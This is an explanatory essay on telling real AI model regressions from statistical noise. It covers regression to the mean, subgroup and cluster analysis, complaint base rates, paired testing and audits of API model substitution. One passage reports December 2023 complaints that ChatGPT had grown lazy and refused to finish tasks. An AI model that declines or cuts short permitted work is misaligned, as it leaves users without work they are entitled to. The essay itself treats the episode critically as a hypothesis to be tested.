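Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and a tester asks each question ten times. By chance, the model will get at least eight answers right on about 55 of the questions, and its average on those will be about 8.2. If the tester asks those 55 again, the average will be about 5, although the model hasn't changed. Users who had an unusually good month with the old version will also tend to have a worse month next, with or without an update.

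Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1. Among the 187 analysed questions that Llama 3 got right at least 80% of the time, performance reliably deteriorated on 105 and improved on none. Among the 454 that it got right at most 20% of the time, performance improved on 163 and deteriorated on none. Cacioli attributes the asymmetry to regression toward the middle of the range.

Luck in the old version's answers can explain only a little of it. If the reliability of the scores is r, the expected score on a repeat test is

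average + r × (first score − average)

Llama 3 averaged 37%, with a reliability of 0.973. A question that scored 90% should therefore score about 89% on a repeat, a drop far too small to count as a reliable change.

Some of the pattern comes from the scale, because a question already at 90% can't gain the two correct answers in ten that Cacioli's method requires for an improvement. The choice of questions exaggerates the pattern further, because Cacioli left out those that both versions always got right or always got wrong. A question that Llama 3 always answered correctly could therefore be counted only if Llama 3.1 missed it at least once. The published totals imply that between 142 and 524 questions were always answered correctly by both versions. Including them reduces the share of high-scoring questions that deteriorated from 56% to between 15% and 32%.

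The remaining losses are probably real, and regression to the mean can help explain them too. A model is often good at particular questions because of quirks of its training that its successor doesn't share, and picking the old version's best questions selects for those quirks. A customer who chose a model because it was exceptionally good at her tasks has made the same kind of selection, so she should expect some loss when the model changes, even if the new version is better on average. Her results would really be worse, but she couldn't conclude from them that other people's were too.

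Cacioli argues that regression to the mean affects all subjects alike, so it can't explain why Llama got worse in physics and Qwen in law. The argument is incomplete, because regression to the mean would lower results in any subject where the old version happened to do unusually well.

A tester can remove the part of the apparent drop that is due to luck by using separate answers for selection and measurement. After picking the questions on which the old version did best, the tester asks the old version those questions again and compares the new version's scores with this second set.

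### Groups defined after the update

People who complain are a group selected for bad results. Suppose 1,000 users each have ten conversations a week, and every conversation has a constant 70% chance of going well. In a given week, about 47 users will have four or fewer good conversations. If those 47 complain and the vendor studies only them, their success rate will appear to have fallen from about 70% to 37%. The following week it will return to about 70% even if the vendor does nothing, so a useless fix will appear to have worked.

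Users who stay are a selected group too. Comparing only them in an A/B test undoes the benefit of random assignment, because each version may have driven away different people.

Complaints can still suggest which group to examine, but membership should depend on what users did before the update. When Claude Code users complained that the model had become forgetful, Anthropic could have listed everyone who had regularly returned to old sessions in the month before the update, including those who never complained, and compared their results with and without the change. Similarly, *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines?* requires medical guidelines, in principle, to ignore a subgroup finding if patients acquired the characteristic that defines the subgroup only after random assignment.

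### Ways to check a subgroup claim

The first safeguard is to name the groups and the expected direction of the effect before looking at the results. Peto's example is drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Doctors expected these to work better the sooner a patient received them, so in some trials researchers decided in advance to divide patients by the hours since their symptoms began. Peto gives a single planned comparison somewhat more weight than others, but warns that a long list of planned subgroups can still give seriously wrong answers.

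The analyst should also run an interaction test, which tests the difference between the groups. Sherry and colleagues found that 29 of the 55 cancer trials claiming a subgroup difference reported no such test. Even an interaction test isn't enough if the analyst picked the groups after seeing the results. In ISIS-2, the difference between people born under Libra or Gemini and everyone else has a p-value of about 0.002, but there are 66 possible pairs of star signs, and a Bonferroni correction for them raises the p-value above 0.1.

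Partial pooling moves each group's result towards the overall result, and moves noisy results further:

pooled estimate = overall effect + w × (group's effect − overall effect), where w = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the group's effect and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across groups. Suppose an update raises approval by 2 points overall but lowers it by 6 in one small group, and τ is 2. If SE is 4, then w is 0.2 and the pooled estimate is a gain of 0.4 points. If more data reduces SE to 1, then w is 0.8 and the estimate is a loss of 4.4 points.

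Peto recommends an informal version of this: doctors use the overall result as a guide for every subgroup and give little weight to the subgroup's own figures. That makes sense for aspirin, since patients' bodies are broadly alike. It is riskier for software, where a bug can ruin one kind of session without affecting the others. If most groups have nearly the same effect, τ will be small, and pooling will hide a real loss in the one group that differs.

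Peto also suggests looking at a related outcome that gives clearer results, such as the return of a cancer instead of death. A vendor could track retried requests, which are much more common than cancelled subscriptions.

Replication, which means repeating the comparison on new data, is rare even in medicine. Maestro Database's *evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of sub group claims* (2017) summarises a survey of 117 subgroup claims made in clinical trial abstracts. The trials' own data supported only 46 of the claims. Later researchers had tried to confirm five of those 46, and none found a significant difference. Some of the five may still be true, since such tests need a lot of data to detect a real difference.

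A team of methodologists combined most of these considerations into a checklist called ICEMAN. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, list five questions for randomised trials:

1. Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference?
2. Does earlier evidence support it?
3. Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
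4. Did the researchers test only a few characteristics, or allow for the number they tested?
5. If the characteristic is a continuous quantity, such as age, did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs?

The last question would apply to a critic who divided users at 6, 12 and 14 months of experience and reported only the cut-off that showed a loss. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* recommends analysing continuous variables on their natural scale, partly because dividing people into categories reduces statistical power.

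The answers lead to a credibility rating from very low to high. "Very low" roughly means that the difference has less than a 25% chance of being real, and "high" that it has more than a 75% chance. When Sherry and colleagues applied ICEMAN to 101 claims from cancer trials, they rated 94 as low or very low, 7 as moderate and none as high.

Schandelmaier and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary and that too few researchers have repeated subgroup analyses to check whether these ratings are accurate. The checklist assesses only claims that a difference exists, so a vendor can't cite a low rating for a complaint as evidence that all groups fared equally well.

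### Automated searches for weak slices

Nobody can name every important group in advance, so researchers have built programs that search test data for slices on which a model does badly. The more slices a program tests, the more weak ones it will find by chance. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which describes an early program of this kind, warns that the problem is worst with small samples and compares several corrections for it.

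*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) shows how much a finding can shrink on new data. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 115 questions about long documents and split the results into two parts, one for finding patterns and one for checking them. In the first part, 20 of 34 question properties were associated with a gap in error rates of at least 10 percentage points. Only one of these passed a further screen for chance results. Its gap was 36 points in the first part (p = 0.008) but 5 points in the second. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would have ruled out this finding without the second part, because its adjusted p-value was 0.28.

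Checks this strict miss many real differences when there are so few questions. In simulations with similar sample sizes, Repantis and colleagues' method confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be at least 36 points for the method to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

When a language model searches for patterns, false findings can outnumber true ones. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tested several methods in which a language model proposes patterns in another model's behaviour. Between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. The researchers then used half of the queries to find patterns and the other half to test them with new answers. This reduced the false share to around their 10% target, but the methods also found 36% fewer true patterns on average.

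A search can also find real failures and still mislead the person who reads the results. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) asked 15 people to look at groups of photographs in which an image model had often failed to detect an object, and to describe what they thought each group had in common. The researchers then tested each description on other photographs that matched it. People were right more often with groups found by search programs than with random errors. But descriptions that fitted most of the photographs in a group were no more likely to be right than those that fitted fewer, and different people often described the same group differently.

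A program that searches for slices, or groups of photographs on which a model does badly, selects photographs partly because the model failed on them. If it collects ten photographs of snowy stop signs that the model missed, it may have left out a hundred others that the model recognised. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) notes that a model that does badly on a discovered slice often does not do badly on the complete group that the slice seems to represent. Before concluding that an update made a model worse at legal questions, for example, a vendor should collect a new sample of legal questions and run both versions on all of them.

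## Why complaints cluster even when nothing has changed

Vendors often start looking for a regression because of a complaint cluster, which is a group of similar complaints close together in time, place or type of use. They seldom start because of a slice of test data. A regression can cause a cluster, but so can several other things, and a product with millions of users will have clusters in most months whether or not the vendor has changed anything.

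### Chance and the choice of boundary

Suppose a vendor sorts its users into 1,000 groups by country, subscription plan and kind of work, and each group sends an average of four complaints a week. If complaints are independent and the average never changes, the number from one group in one week follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k complaints) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Here λ, the average number of complaints per group per week, is 4. A group then has a 0.8% chance of sending ten or more complaints in a week and a 0.09% chance of sending twelve or more. Across 1,000 groups, about eight will send at least ten in an ordinary week. In about 60% of weeks, at least one group will send twelve or more, three times its average. Real complaints cluster even more, because some people post repeatedly and one post prompts others.

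The calculation assumes that the vendor defined the groups in advance, but people who notice a cluster usually define the group afterwards, to fit the complaints they have seen. Epidemiologists compare this to a Texas sharpshooter who fires at a wall and then paints a target around the hole. *Cancer clusters in the USA* (Goodman, Naiman and colleagues, 2012) also describes "boundary shrinkage", drawing the boundary so tightly around the cases that it inflates the rate inside. Suppose 10,000 people in 20 equal offices send ten complaints a week on average, or 1 per 1,000 people. In about one week in four, some office of 500 people will send at least three. A boundary around that office gives a rate of at least 6 per 1,000.

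With enough possible boundaries, an analysis can find an implausibly large number of apparent clusters. Goodman and colleagues cite a county-by-county analysis of 85 cancers in Minnesota that found 100,000 "clusters". About 10,000 had at least twice the statewide rate, and 1,500 were statistically significant, no more than chance would produce.

Users can also choose the starting date after the fact, and software updates are frequent enough that they have many dates to choose from. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 on 10 April 2026 to version 2.1.116 on 20 April. At that pace, a cluster of complaints starting on any day would have followed an update by a day or two.

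### Publicity

Only a small share of people with a problem report it, so a rise in that share looks like a decline in quality. If 1,000 users have problems in a week and 2% of them post about it, the vendor sees 20 complaints. If a widely read thread raises the share to 20%, the vendor sees 200, even though the same number of users had problems.

Publicity can also make people feel worse through the nocebo effect, in which patients who expect a treatment to harm them develop symptoms that the treatment doesn't cause. *The Nocebo Effect* describes how reports of side effects rose from 14 in 30 years to more than 1,400 in 18 months after New Zealand pharmacies switched to a new version of a thyroid hormone tablet in 2007 and 2008. The new tablets looked and tasted different but had the same active ingredient. After a similar change in France in 2017, which the media covered widely, patients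 reported about 32,000 adverse effects, 42% of the national total for the year. Researchers cited in *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* found no pharmacological explanation.

A case in Israel weakens the nocebo explanation. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* reports that after a manufacturer changed the same kind of tablet in 2011, doctors and other professionals began hearing of problems without knowing about the change. They could not have led their patients to expect harm. Most of the reports described signs of too much or too little thyroid hormone, which is what patients would notice if their bodies absorbed a different dose. Some patients may therefore have had a real problem, and so may some in New Zealand and France.

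A vendor can cause a surge in reports. During its Codex investigation, OpenAI released a better feedback command and publicised it to get enough reports to compare different kinds of hardware. That was sensible, but it meant nobody could compare the number of reports before and after.

Some users also expect a decline before it happens. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, one Reddit user advised others to save screenshots as proof for when the company quietly made it worse. People who follow this advice will probably find mistakes to save, since every model makes them.

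### New habits and runs of bad luck

People learn a product's flaws gradually. Suppose a model has 50 weaknesses, and a user has a 5% chance of running into each one in a given week. After one week the user will have seen two or three of them, and after ten weeks about 20. The model fails as often as it did at the start, but the user now knows of many more things it can't do.

People should become disillusioned in this way at different times, depending on when they started using the model. This can produce a sudden cluster of complaints only if many people started at about the same time, as they do after a major launch.

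Users may also move on to harder work once a tool has handled the easy part, which lowers their success rate just as the growing share of coding conversations did in the Simpson's paradox example. The Codex investigation found some evidence of this. Tibo reports that more and more sessions were using compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has grown too long, clears it and continues from the summary. OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance fell with each compaction in a session, so the average user's results could get worse while the model stayed the same. But the number of turns and tokens per session had hardly changed, which is evidence against a general move to bigger tasks. OpenAI also found that it could improve compaction, so part of the problem was in the product.

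Finally, people see trends in random results. Four weekly results in random order will run from best to worst one time in 24. Among a million users of an unchanged model, about 42,000 would see their results get worse every week for a month. Just as many would see their results improve every week, but they have much less reason to post about it.

### How often health investigators find a cause

Public health agencies have investigated suspected clusters for decades, so they have a rough base rate. Goodman and colleagues reviewed 428 state and federal investigations of suspected cancer clusters in American communities between 1990 and 2011. These covered 567 types or categories of cancer:

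| Result | Number | Share of 567 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators confirmed an excess of cases | 72 | 13% |
| They linked the excess to a suspected exposure | 3 | 0.5% |
| They found a clear cause | 1 | 0.2% |

Asbestos was the one clear cause. Around Charleston, South Carolina, 12 of 19 people with cancer of the lining of the lungs had worked at the naval shipyard. Doctors already knew that asbestos put shipyard workers at risk. The evidence in the other two cases, in Massachusetts and New Jersey, was weaker and applied to only one sex.

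Even the 13% may be too high. Residents asked for investigations because they had noticed unusually many cases, so some of these excesses would be statistically significant by chance alone. The review also counts as confirmed some clusters that Texas recommended for further study without clear evidence of a raised rate. Agencies had already settled most enquiries by telephone, so the 428 they investigated were among the more plausible ones.

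A software company should not assume from these figures that its own clusters are false. Cancer clusters are hard to trace because the disease can take decades to develop, people move house, and usually nobody has measured what they were exposed to. A faulty server produces a bad answer within seconds. The vendor also logs its changes and can often run the old version again on the same prompts, whereas an epidemiologist can't observe the same town without its factory. For example, OpenAI tested every release of the Codex command-line tool from version 0.40 onwards and compared the exact tokens that reached the model across months of server software. After Anthropic found the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, it tested its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the related code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

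Goodman and colleagues note that investigators have had much more success finding causes for clusters of infectious disease and for clusters of cancer among people who share an occupation. A software fault is more like those cases than like a neighbourhood cluster, because the affected users share a specific exposure that investigators can look up. Nobody seems to have counted how many clusters of complaints about AI products turn out to have a cause, so there is no comparable base rate.

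### The usual level of discontent

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) measured how much people complain in normal times, which vendors need to know. The study collected 668,063 Reddit posts about AI systems from October 2022 to December 2025 and used a language model to classify the tone of posts that mentioned a single model. It rated 38% of them negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral. A page of 20 such posts would therefore contain about seven or eight complaints in an ordinary week.

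The true share of negative posts may be somewhat lower. In a check of 150 posts, the classifier rated about 51 as negative, while most human raters agreed on that label for only 42. Reddit users are also more technical than most, and satisfied people may not post.

The normal share of negative posts differs between companies and changes over time. For OpenAI, it rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. For Anthropic, it fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025. At the end of 2025, a week with 40% negative posts would have been better than usual for OpenAI and much worse than usual for Anthropic.

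The study also compared posts before and after 35 model releases, using periods of between 25 and 131 days, depending on the company. The mix of positive, neutral and negative posts changed significantly around 17 of them, when chance would account for about two. The tests treat posts as independent, although the same people post repeatedly, so 17 is probably too many. Some of the largest changes were:

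| Release | Positive posts (points) | Negative posts (points) | What users were discussing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 | Public launch of Claude Code |
| Claude 4.1 | −0.5 | +6.4 | A fault Anthropic acknowledged; new weekly limits |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 | Loss of GPT-4o; broken workflows |
| GPT-5.1 | +3.1 | −4.3 | Fewer complaints about GPT-5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 | Errors and downtime as demand surged |

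The negative share fell after 11 of the 17 releases, so a general dislike of change is a poor explanation for a wave of complaints. The complaints after Claude 4.1 had two identifiable causes, a server fault and a new usage policy, which would have annoyed people whichever model they were using.

DeepSeek R1 shows why a vendor should look at the share of posts that are complaints as well as the number. Posts about DeepSeek rose from 119 in the 25 days before R1's release to 2,253 in the 25 days after. Even if the negative share had stayed the same, the number of negative posts would have grown about 19-fold.

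### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within a few months many users were convinced it had got worse. One subscriber, quoted by VentureBeat, said it had gone from assistant sous-chef to dishwasher. On 13 July Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice-president of product, denied the company had made GPT-4 "dumber" and said each new version was smarter than the last. He suggested that people who used it more heavily were noticing problems they had missed before, and asked for examples.

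Willison (2023) also thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off, but he complained that outsiders couldn't check because OpenAI published no proper release notes. According to The Decoder, many of the complaints were about differences between GPT-4 in ChatGPT, whose integration OpenAI regularly adjusted, and GPT-4 through the API. A week after Welinder's denial, OpenAI acknowledged that most metrics had improved but that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse".

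*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), published the same month, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and seemed to prove that the model had declined. The March version correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers and the June version only 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the results reversed, because the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that nobody had shown a loss of capability, meaning what it can do with a suitable prompt.

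Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test, and accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. People usually quote this result, and the objection about using only primes doesn't apply to it. The June version classified almost every number as composite, which is no better than random guessing on a balanced test.

The 84% doesn't show that the March version could test for primes, though. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 67% of those are even or end in 5. A model that called these numbers composite and everything else prime would also score about 84%. We can't tell from the score whether GPT-4 used this shortcut.

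Most of the fall came from a change in how the model responded to one instruction. Chen and colleagues had asked it to think step by step, which raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% but made no difference to the June version. The June version didn't follow the instruction, and its answers averaged four characters instead of 638. Accuracy also fell, from 83.6% to 35.2%, when the model had to count the "happy numbers" in a range (numbers that reach 1 if one repeatedly adds up the squares of their digits), a task it couldn't pass by favouring "yes" or "no". The June version again left out the reasoning, so here too a different prompt might have shown that it could still do the task.

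Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore right that the tests did not show the model had lost any ability. But they acknowledged that this is little comfort to someone whose prompts have stopped working. For that person, the June version was a regression, even if other prompts would have worked.

The study was weaker evidence about the complaints. Presumably few of the people complaining were asking about prime numbers, and some had started complaining before the June version existed. Welinder's explanation may have been right for many of these people, but he had no published data to support it either.

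### The winter hypothesis

In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy and was refusing to finish tasks. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said the change was not intentional. Some users suggested that the model had learned from its training data that people do less work in December and was imitating them because its system prompt included the date.

The developer Rob Lynch tested the idea on GPT-4 Turbo by giving it the same programming task 477 times with a system prompt dated May and 477 times with one dated December. According to figures Willison reproduced, the answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a drop of 5%, with a p-value below 0.0000003. The AI researcher Ian Arawjo repeated the experiment and found no significant difference.

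A failed replication may have used too few answers to refute the original result. If the effect was as large as Lynch measured, a researcher would have needed about 140 answers for each month to have an 80% chance of detecting it. But even if confirmed, Lynch's result would have been weak support for the hypothesis. A tiny p-value makes sampling noise an unlikely explanation for the difference between two prompts, but it doesn't show that the difference is related to winter. Any two dates might produce slightly different answers, so he would have needed to test all twelve months. A 5% shorter program is also not necessarily worse, and writing one is very different from refusing to do the work. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the hypothesis unproven.

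### Real faults mistaken for ordinary variation

A vendor that knows all this can dismiss complaints too readily. Suppose it sees 100 clusters of complaints a year and real faults cause ten of them. If it attributes every cluster to chance, publicity or bored users, it will be right 90% of the time and will miss every fault.

Anthropic made a milder version of this mistake twice. The server faults of 2025 at first looked like normal variation in performance, as InfoQ reports, and so did the first complaints about Claude Code in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that executives initially blamed the 2026 complaints on deliberate changes listed in the company's public changelog, which would not list bugs introduced by accident.

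Several simultaneous faults can look much like noise. According to Anthropic, the combined effect of the three changes in 2026 looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Chance would produce equally inconsistent reports, so a vendor can't tell from inconsistency alone whether there is a fault. Anthropic says users made it possible to find the causes by sending reports through its feedback command or posting specific, reproducible examples.

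## How to test a cluster of complaints

A vendor can test a cluster of complaints in seven steps, starting with counting the reports and ending with removing the change that may have caused them. In the invented example below, users complain that a coding assistant forgets what it was doing, and the vendor suspects this happens in sessions resumed after a break.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
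|---|---|---|
| 1. Define a case | Raw complaints | A written rule and the list of reports that meet it |
| 2. Find the denominator | That list and usage records | Reports per 1,000 users of each feature |
| 3. Check the dates | Dates of the cases and of every change | A short list of possible causes |
| 4. Test on fresh cases | One suspected cause and new sessions | Failure rates with and without it |
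| 5. Reproduce the failure | The complainants' version, settings and session history | A failure that engineers can trigger |
| 6. Compare old and new | The same prompts, run on both versions | The number of prompts on which each did better |
| 7. Undo the change | The suspected change | Whether the failures stop |

If engineers can reproduce the failure on the first attempt, they can skip most of this procedure and look for the cause. The full procedure is for intermittent failures.

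### Defining and counting cases

A case definition is a written rule for which complaints count. Here, a complaint might count if the model repeats or contradicts a step it completed earlier in the same session, and the user has supplied the conversation or its session number. The rule describes the symptom but leaves out the suspected cause. If it covered only resumed sessions, the vendor couldn't learn whether resuming matters, because every case would come from a resumed session. Two people should apply the rule separately to the same 50 complaints and rewrite it if they often disagree.

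A definition as broad as "the assistant got worse" merges unrelated faults. Claude Code users in 2026 were reporting the effects of three changes made on different dates, so a single count would have had no clear starting point. A very narrow definition leaves too few cases to analyse. The vendor also has to keep the definition fixed once counting begins, or the earlier and later counts won't be comparable.

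A complaint rate is the number of reports divided by the number of people who could have had the problem. Suppose 20,000 users resumed an old session this week and sent 40 reports of forgetfulness, while the other 180,000 users sent 30. That is 2 reports per 1,000 users compared with 0.17, a twelvefold difference. A vendor can often get such figures without staff reading conversations. Anthropic, for example, studied how people use Claude Code through a privacy-preserving analysis of about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people.

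The twelvefold difference may still be misleading, because people who resume sessions may use the product more or complain more readily. The vendor can check how often each group reports other problems:

| Reports from | Forgetfulness | Other problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who resumed a session | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Other users | 30 | 570 | 600 |

Users who resumed a session reported other problems about 2.5 times as often as everyone else, so part of the difference probably has nothing to do with forgetfulness.

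### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators often have reports of side effects but no reliable count of the people who took the drug. They use the proportional reporting ratio, which needs only the reports:

PRR = share of the group's reports that concern the problem / the same share among everyone else

In the example, the ratio is (40/200) / (30/600) = 20% / 5% = 4, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 6.2. A common rule in drug safety is to look further when the ratio is at least 2 and there are at least three reports. The European Medicines Agency uses this ratio to analyse side-effect reports.

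A high ratio is a reason to investigate. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) applied the method to British reports and found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably due to the patient's disease, and 17% needed further evaluation. A software vendor should likewise expect many of its signals to be known bugs or to result from users' projects being difficult.

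The ratio corrects for publicity that increases all kinds of complaint equally, but not for publicity about one problem. Suppose only 10 of the 200 reports from users who resumed sessions had been about forgetfulness, giving a ratio of 1. If a popular thread about resumed sessions then prompted 50 more of these users to report forgetfulness, the share would rise to 60 of 250 and the ratio to 4.8, even though the assistant was failing no more often.

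Publicity can also hide a real signal. In the original table, if publicity prompted the users who resumed sessions to send another 600 complaints about usage limits, forgetfulness would make up 40 of their 800 reports, or 5%. The ratio would then be 1 instead of 4.

### Dates and scan statistics

Before comparing dates with the change log, the vendor needs to know whether the reports bunch together in time more than chance would explain. A scan statistic is the largest number of reports in any window of a fixed length, such as seven days. The analyst calculates it, then simulates thousands of periods in which reports arrive at random at the same average rate, and checks how often the busiest seven days reach that number.

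Suppose the vendor normally gets two reports a day. The chance of getting at least 24 in a week chosen in advance is less than 1%, but the chance that some seven-day stretch in a 90-day period contains at least 24 is about 40%. At the usual 5% level, the threshold for significance is 21 reports for a week chosen in advance and 29 for the busiest seven days of the period.

The calculation assumes that people report independently and that the normal rate is constant. A popular thread or a growing user base can therefore produce a significant cluster even when there is no fault.

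The vendor then lists every change that began before the first cases and reached the people affected. The list has to cover numbered releases, changes to every layer of the system, and any experiments on part of the traffic. Users may take days to notice a fault, so the search should go back at least a week or two.

If a product changes as often as Claude Code, complaints that start around the time of an update are weak evidence that the update caused them. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists new versions on both 17 and 18 April. Dates are better for ruling causes out, since a change can't have caused complaints that began before it reached any users.

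### Fresh cases and reproduction

The vendor can't confirm a suspected cause with the same complaints that suggested it, just as a tester can't use the same answers to select questions and to measure them. It should sample new sessions at random, whether or not anyone complained about them. If 36 of 300 resumed sessions show the fault and 15 of 300 other sessions do, the difference is 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.6 to 11.4.

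New complaints are a poor substitute for a fresh random sample, because by then people have read what to look for. Even a random sample stops being fresh if the vendor uses it to test one explanation after another.

To reproduce the failure, engineers need to match the affected users' product version, account type, settings, server route and kind of session history. For Anthropic's resumed-session bug, that meant a session idle for more than an hour. During its Codex investigation, OpenAI moved all its employees to the setup that outside users had. Tibo reports that the improved feedback command also let engineers trace a conversation to the exact hardware that handled it.

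Even so, the investigation missed a fault. According to Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a security measure that ran as Codex started gave some commands different environment variables (settings that programs inherit from the user's system) from those in the user's own shell. Codex then fell back to other behaviour without an obvious error message. The change shipped in version 0.43.0 on 1 October 2025. OpenAI's tests of successive versions missed the fault, perhaps because it appeared only in release builds and with certain environment layouts. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and a fix followed the next day. The fault can't explain the first complaints, which began around 15 September.

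A few clean runs don't prove that a failure is absent. If it occurs in 5% of sessions, 20 runs will all be clean 36% of the time. After n clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate of 5% takes about 60 clean runs.

### McNemar's test

Once engineers know which conditions matter, they can run the old and new versions on the same prompts. Judges score the answers without knowing which version produced each one. The vendor removes version names, shuffles the answers and fixes the scoring rule beforehand. Judges may still recognize a version by its style, so it helps to ask them to guess which version produced each answer. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

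Suppose the judges score 200 prompts:

| | New version acceptable | New version unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Old version acceptable | 130 | 30 |
| Old version unacceptable | 15 | 25 |

The old version succeeded on 160 prompts (80%) and the new one on 145 (72.5%). McNemar's test uses only the 45 prompts on which they differed. If the versions were equally good, each of these would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 would happen 3.6% of the time, so the p-value is 0.036. A quick approximation is

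(30 − 15)² / (30 + 15) = 5.0

which is significant at the 5% level because it is above 3.84. An analyst who ignored the pairing and treated the two sets of scores as separate samples would get a p-value of about 0.08 from the same data.

The test has little power when the versions rarely differ. If the new version fails 6 prompts that the old one passed and passes 3 that the old one failed, the p-value is 0.51. The test also treats every prompt as independent evidence, but 200 prompts from five people's projects provide much less evidence than 200 from different people. If answers vary between runs, the vendor should collect several answers to each prompt and compare pass rates instead.

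The judges also have to score what users are complaining about. Keeman and Keeman's automated judge, for example, may have missed whatever people valued in GPT-4o.

### Undoing the change

If the suspected change caused the failures, removing it should stop them and restoring it should bring them back. But complaints often fall even after a fix that does nothing, because of regression to the mean, so the strongest test removes the change for a randomly chosen half of the affected users and compares their failure rate with the other half's.

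An episode from April 2026 shows why users' impressions of a fix aren't enough. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, posting as bcherny, read five transcripts that users had submitted. All five sessions had used high effort, so the lower default effort setting could not be responsible. He noticed that Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn, and suggested turning it off.

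One user replied that changing the setting made a huge difference, and another that the results were just as poor. Both knew they had changed it, and neither reported running the same tasks under the old and new settings. Cherny's comparison was also incomplete, because he didn't say how many turns without reasoning were correct. Anthropic's later report doesn't list adaptive thinking among its three causes.

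Undoing changes one at a time can also mislead when the changes interact. Anthropic found that its length limit hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the system prompt. Removing the limit restored quality, but that doesn't show the limit would have done as much damage on its own.

### Has the API changed?

Outsiders can't see a vendor's change log or usage records, but they can test whether an API still gives the same kind of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect two sets of answers to the same prompts. One comes from the API, and the other comes from a trusted copy of the model or from the same API at an earlier date. They compare answers position by position and count how often the characters or tokens match:

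distance = average match within set A + average match within set B − 2 × average match between the sets

Suppose two answers from the same set match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and two answers from different sets match at 9. The distance between the sets is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If one unchanged model had written both sets, the distance would be close to zero. Shuffling answers between the sets shows how large a distance could arise by chance.

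With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of changes, including watermarking and quantization (storing a model's weights less precisely to save money). Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 served something different from the weights Meta had published. Some differed from the original as much as a different company's model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar, partly because the answers were short.

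The distribution of a model's answers can change without the answers getting worse. On programming problems, the distance between two endpoints' distributions explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. In one case, the distance was large although both endpoints were nearly always wrong, because one wrote incorrect code and the other, a heavily quantized copy of the same model, wrote nonsense.

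A later paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), found that the test detected quantization of smaller models less than 20% of the time, usually at a rate close to the 5% expected by chance. The distance between two unaltered copies of one model could also be large, because providers run it on different software.

Several newer tests address particular weaknesses:

- Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, check where the API's answer ranks among answers from an authentic copy of the model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, this takes one API answer per prompt but typically 100 from the authentic copy. Outsiders can't run it on closed models such as Claude.
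- *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's API with the vendor's official one, using questions at the edge of what a model knows. It detected all 155 substitutions of a cheaper model and raised no false alarm in 16 checks of unchanged models. With only 16 checks, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.
- *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. Honest differences in settings shift all the answers a little, while partial substitution adds individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write.

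*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to monitor an API over time using only the text it returns, at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only methods. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. A tiny change in the model can break the tie, so one of the two tokens stops appearing. To find these prompts, the method sends many random prompts three times each, at the setting with the least randomness, and keeps those that give more than one answer. On most of the endpoints tested, finding enough of them took fewer than 1,500 requests.

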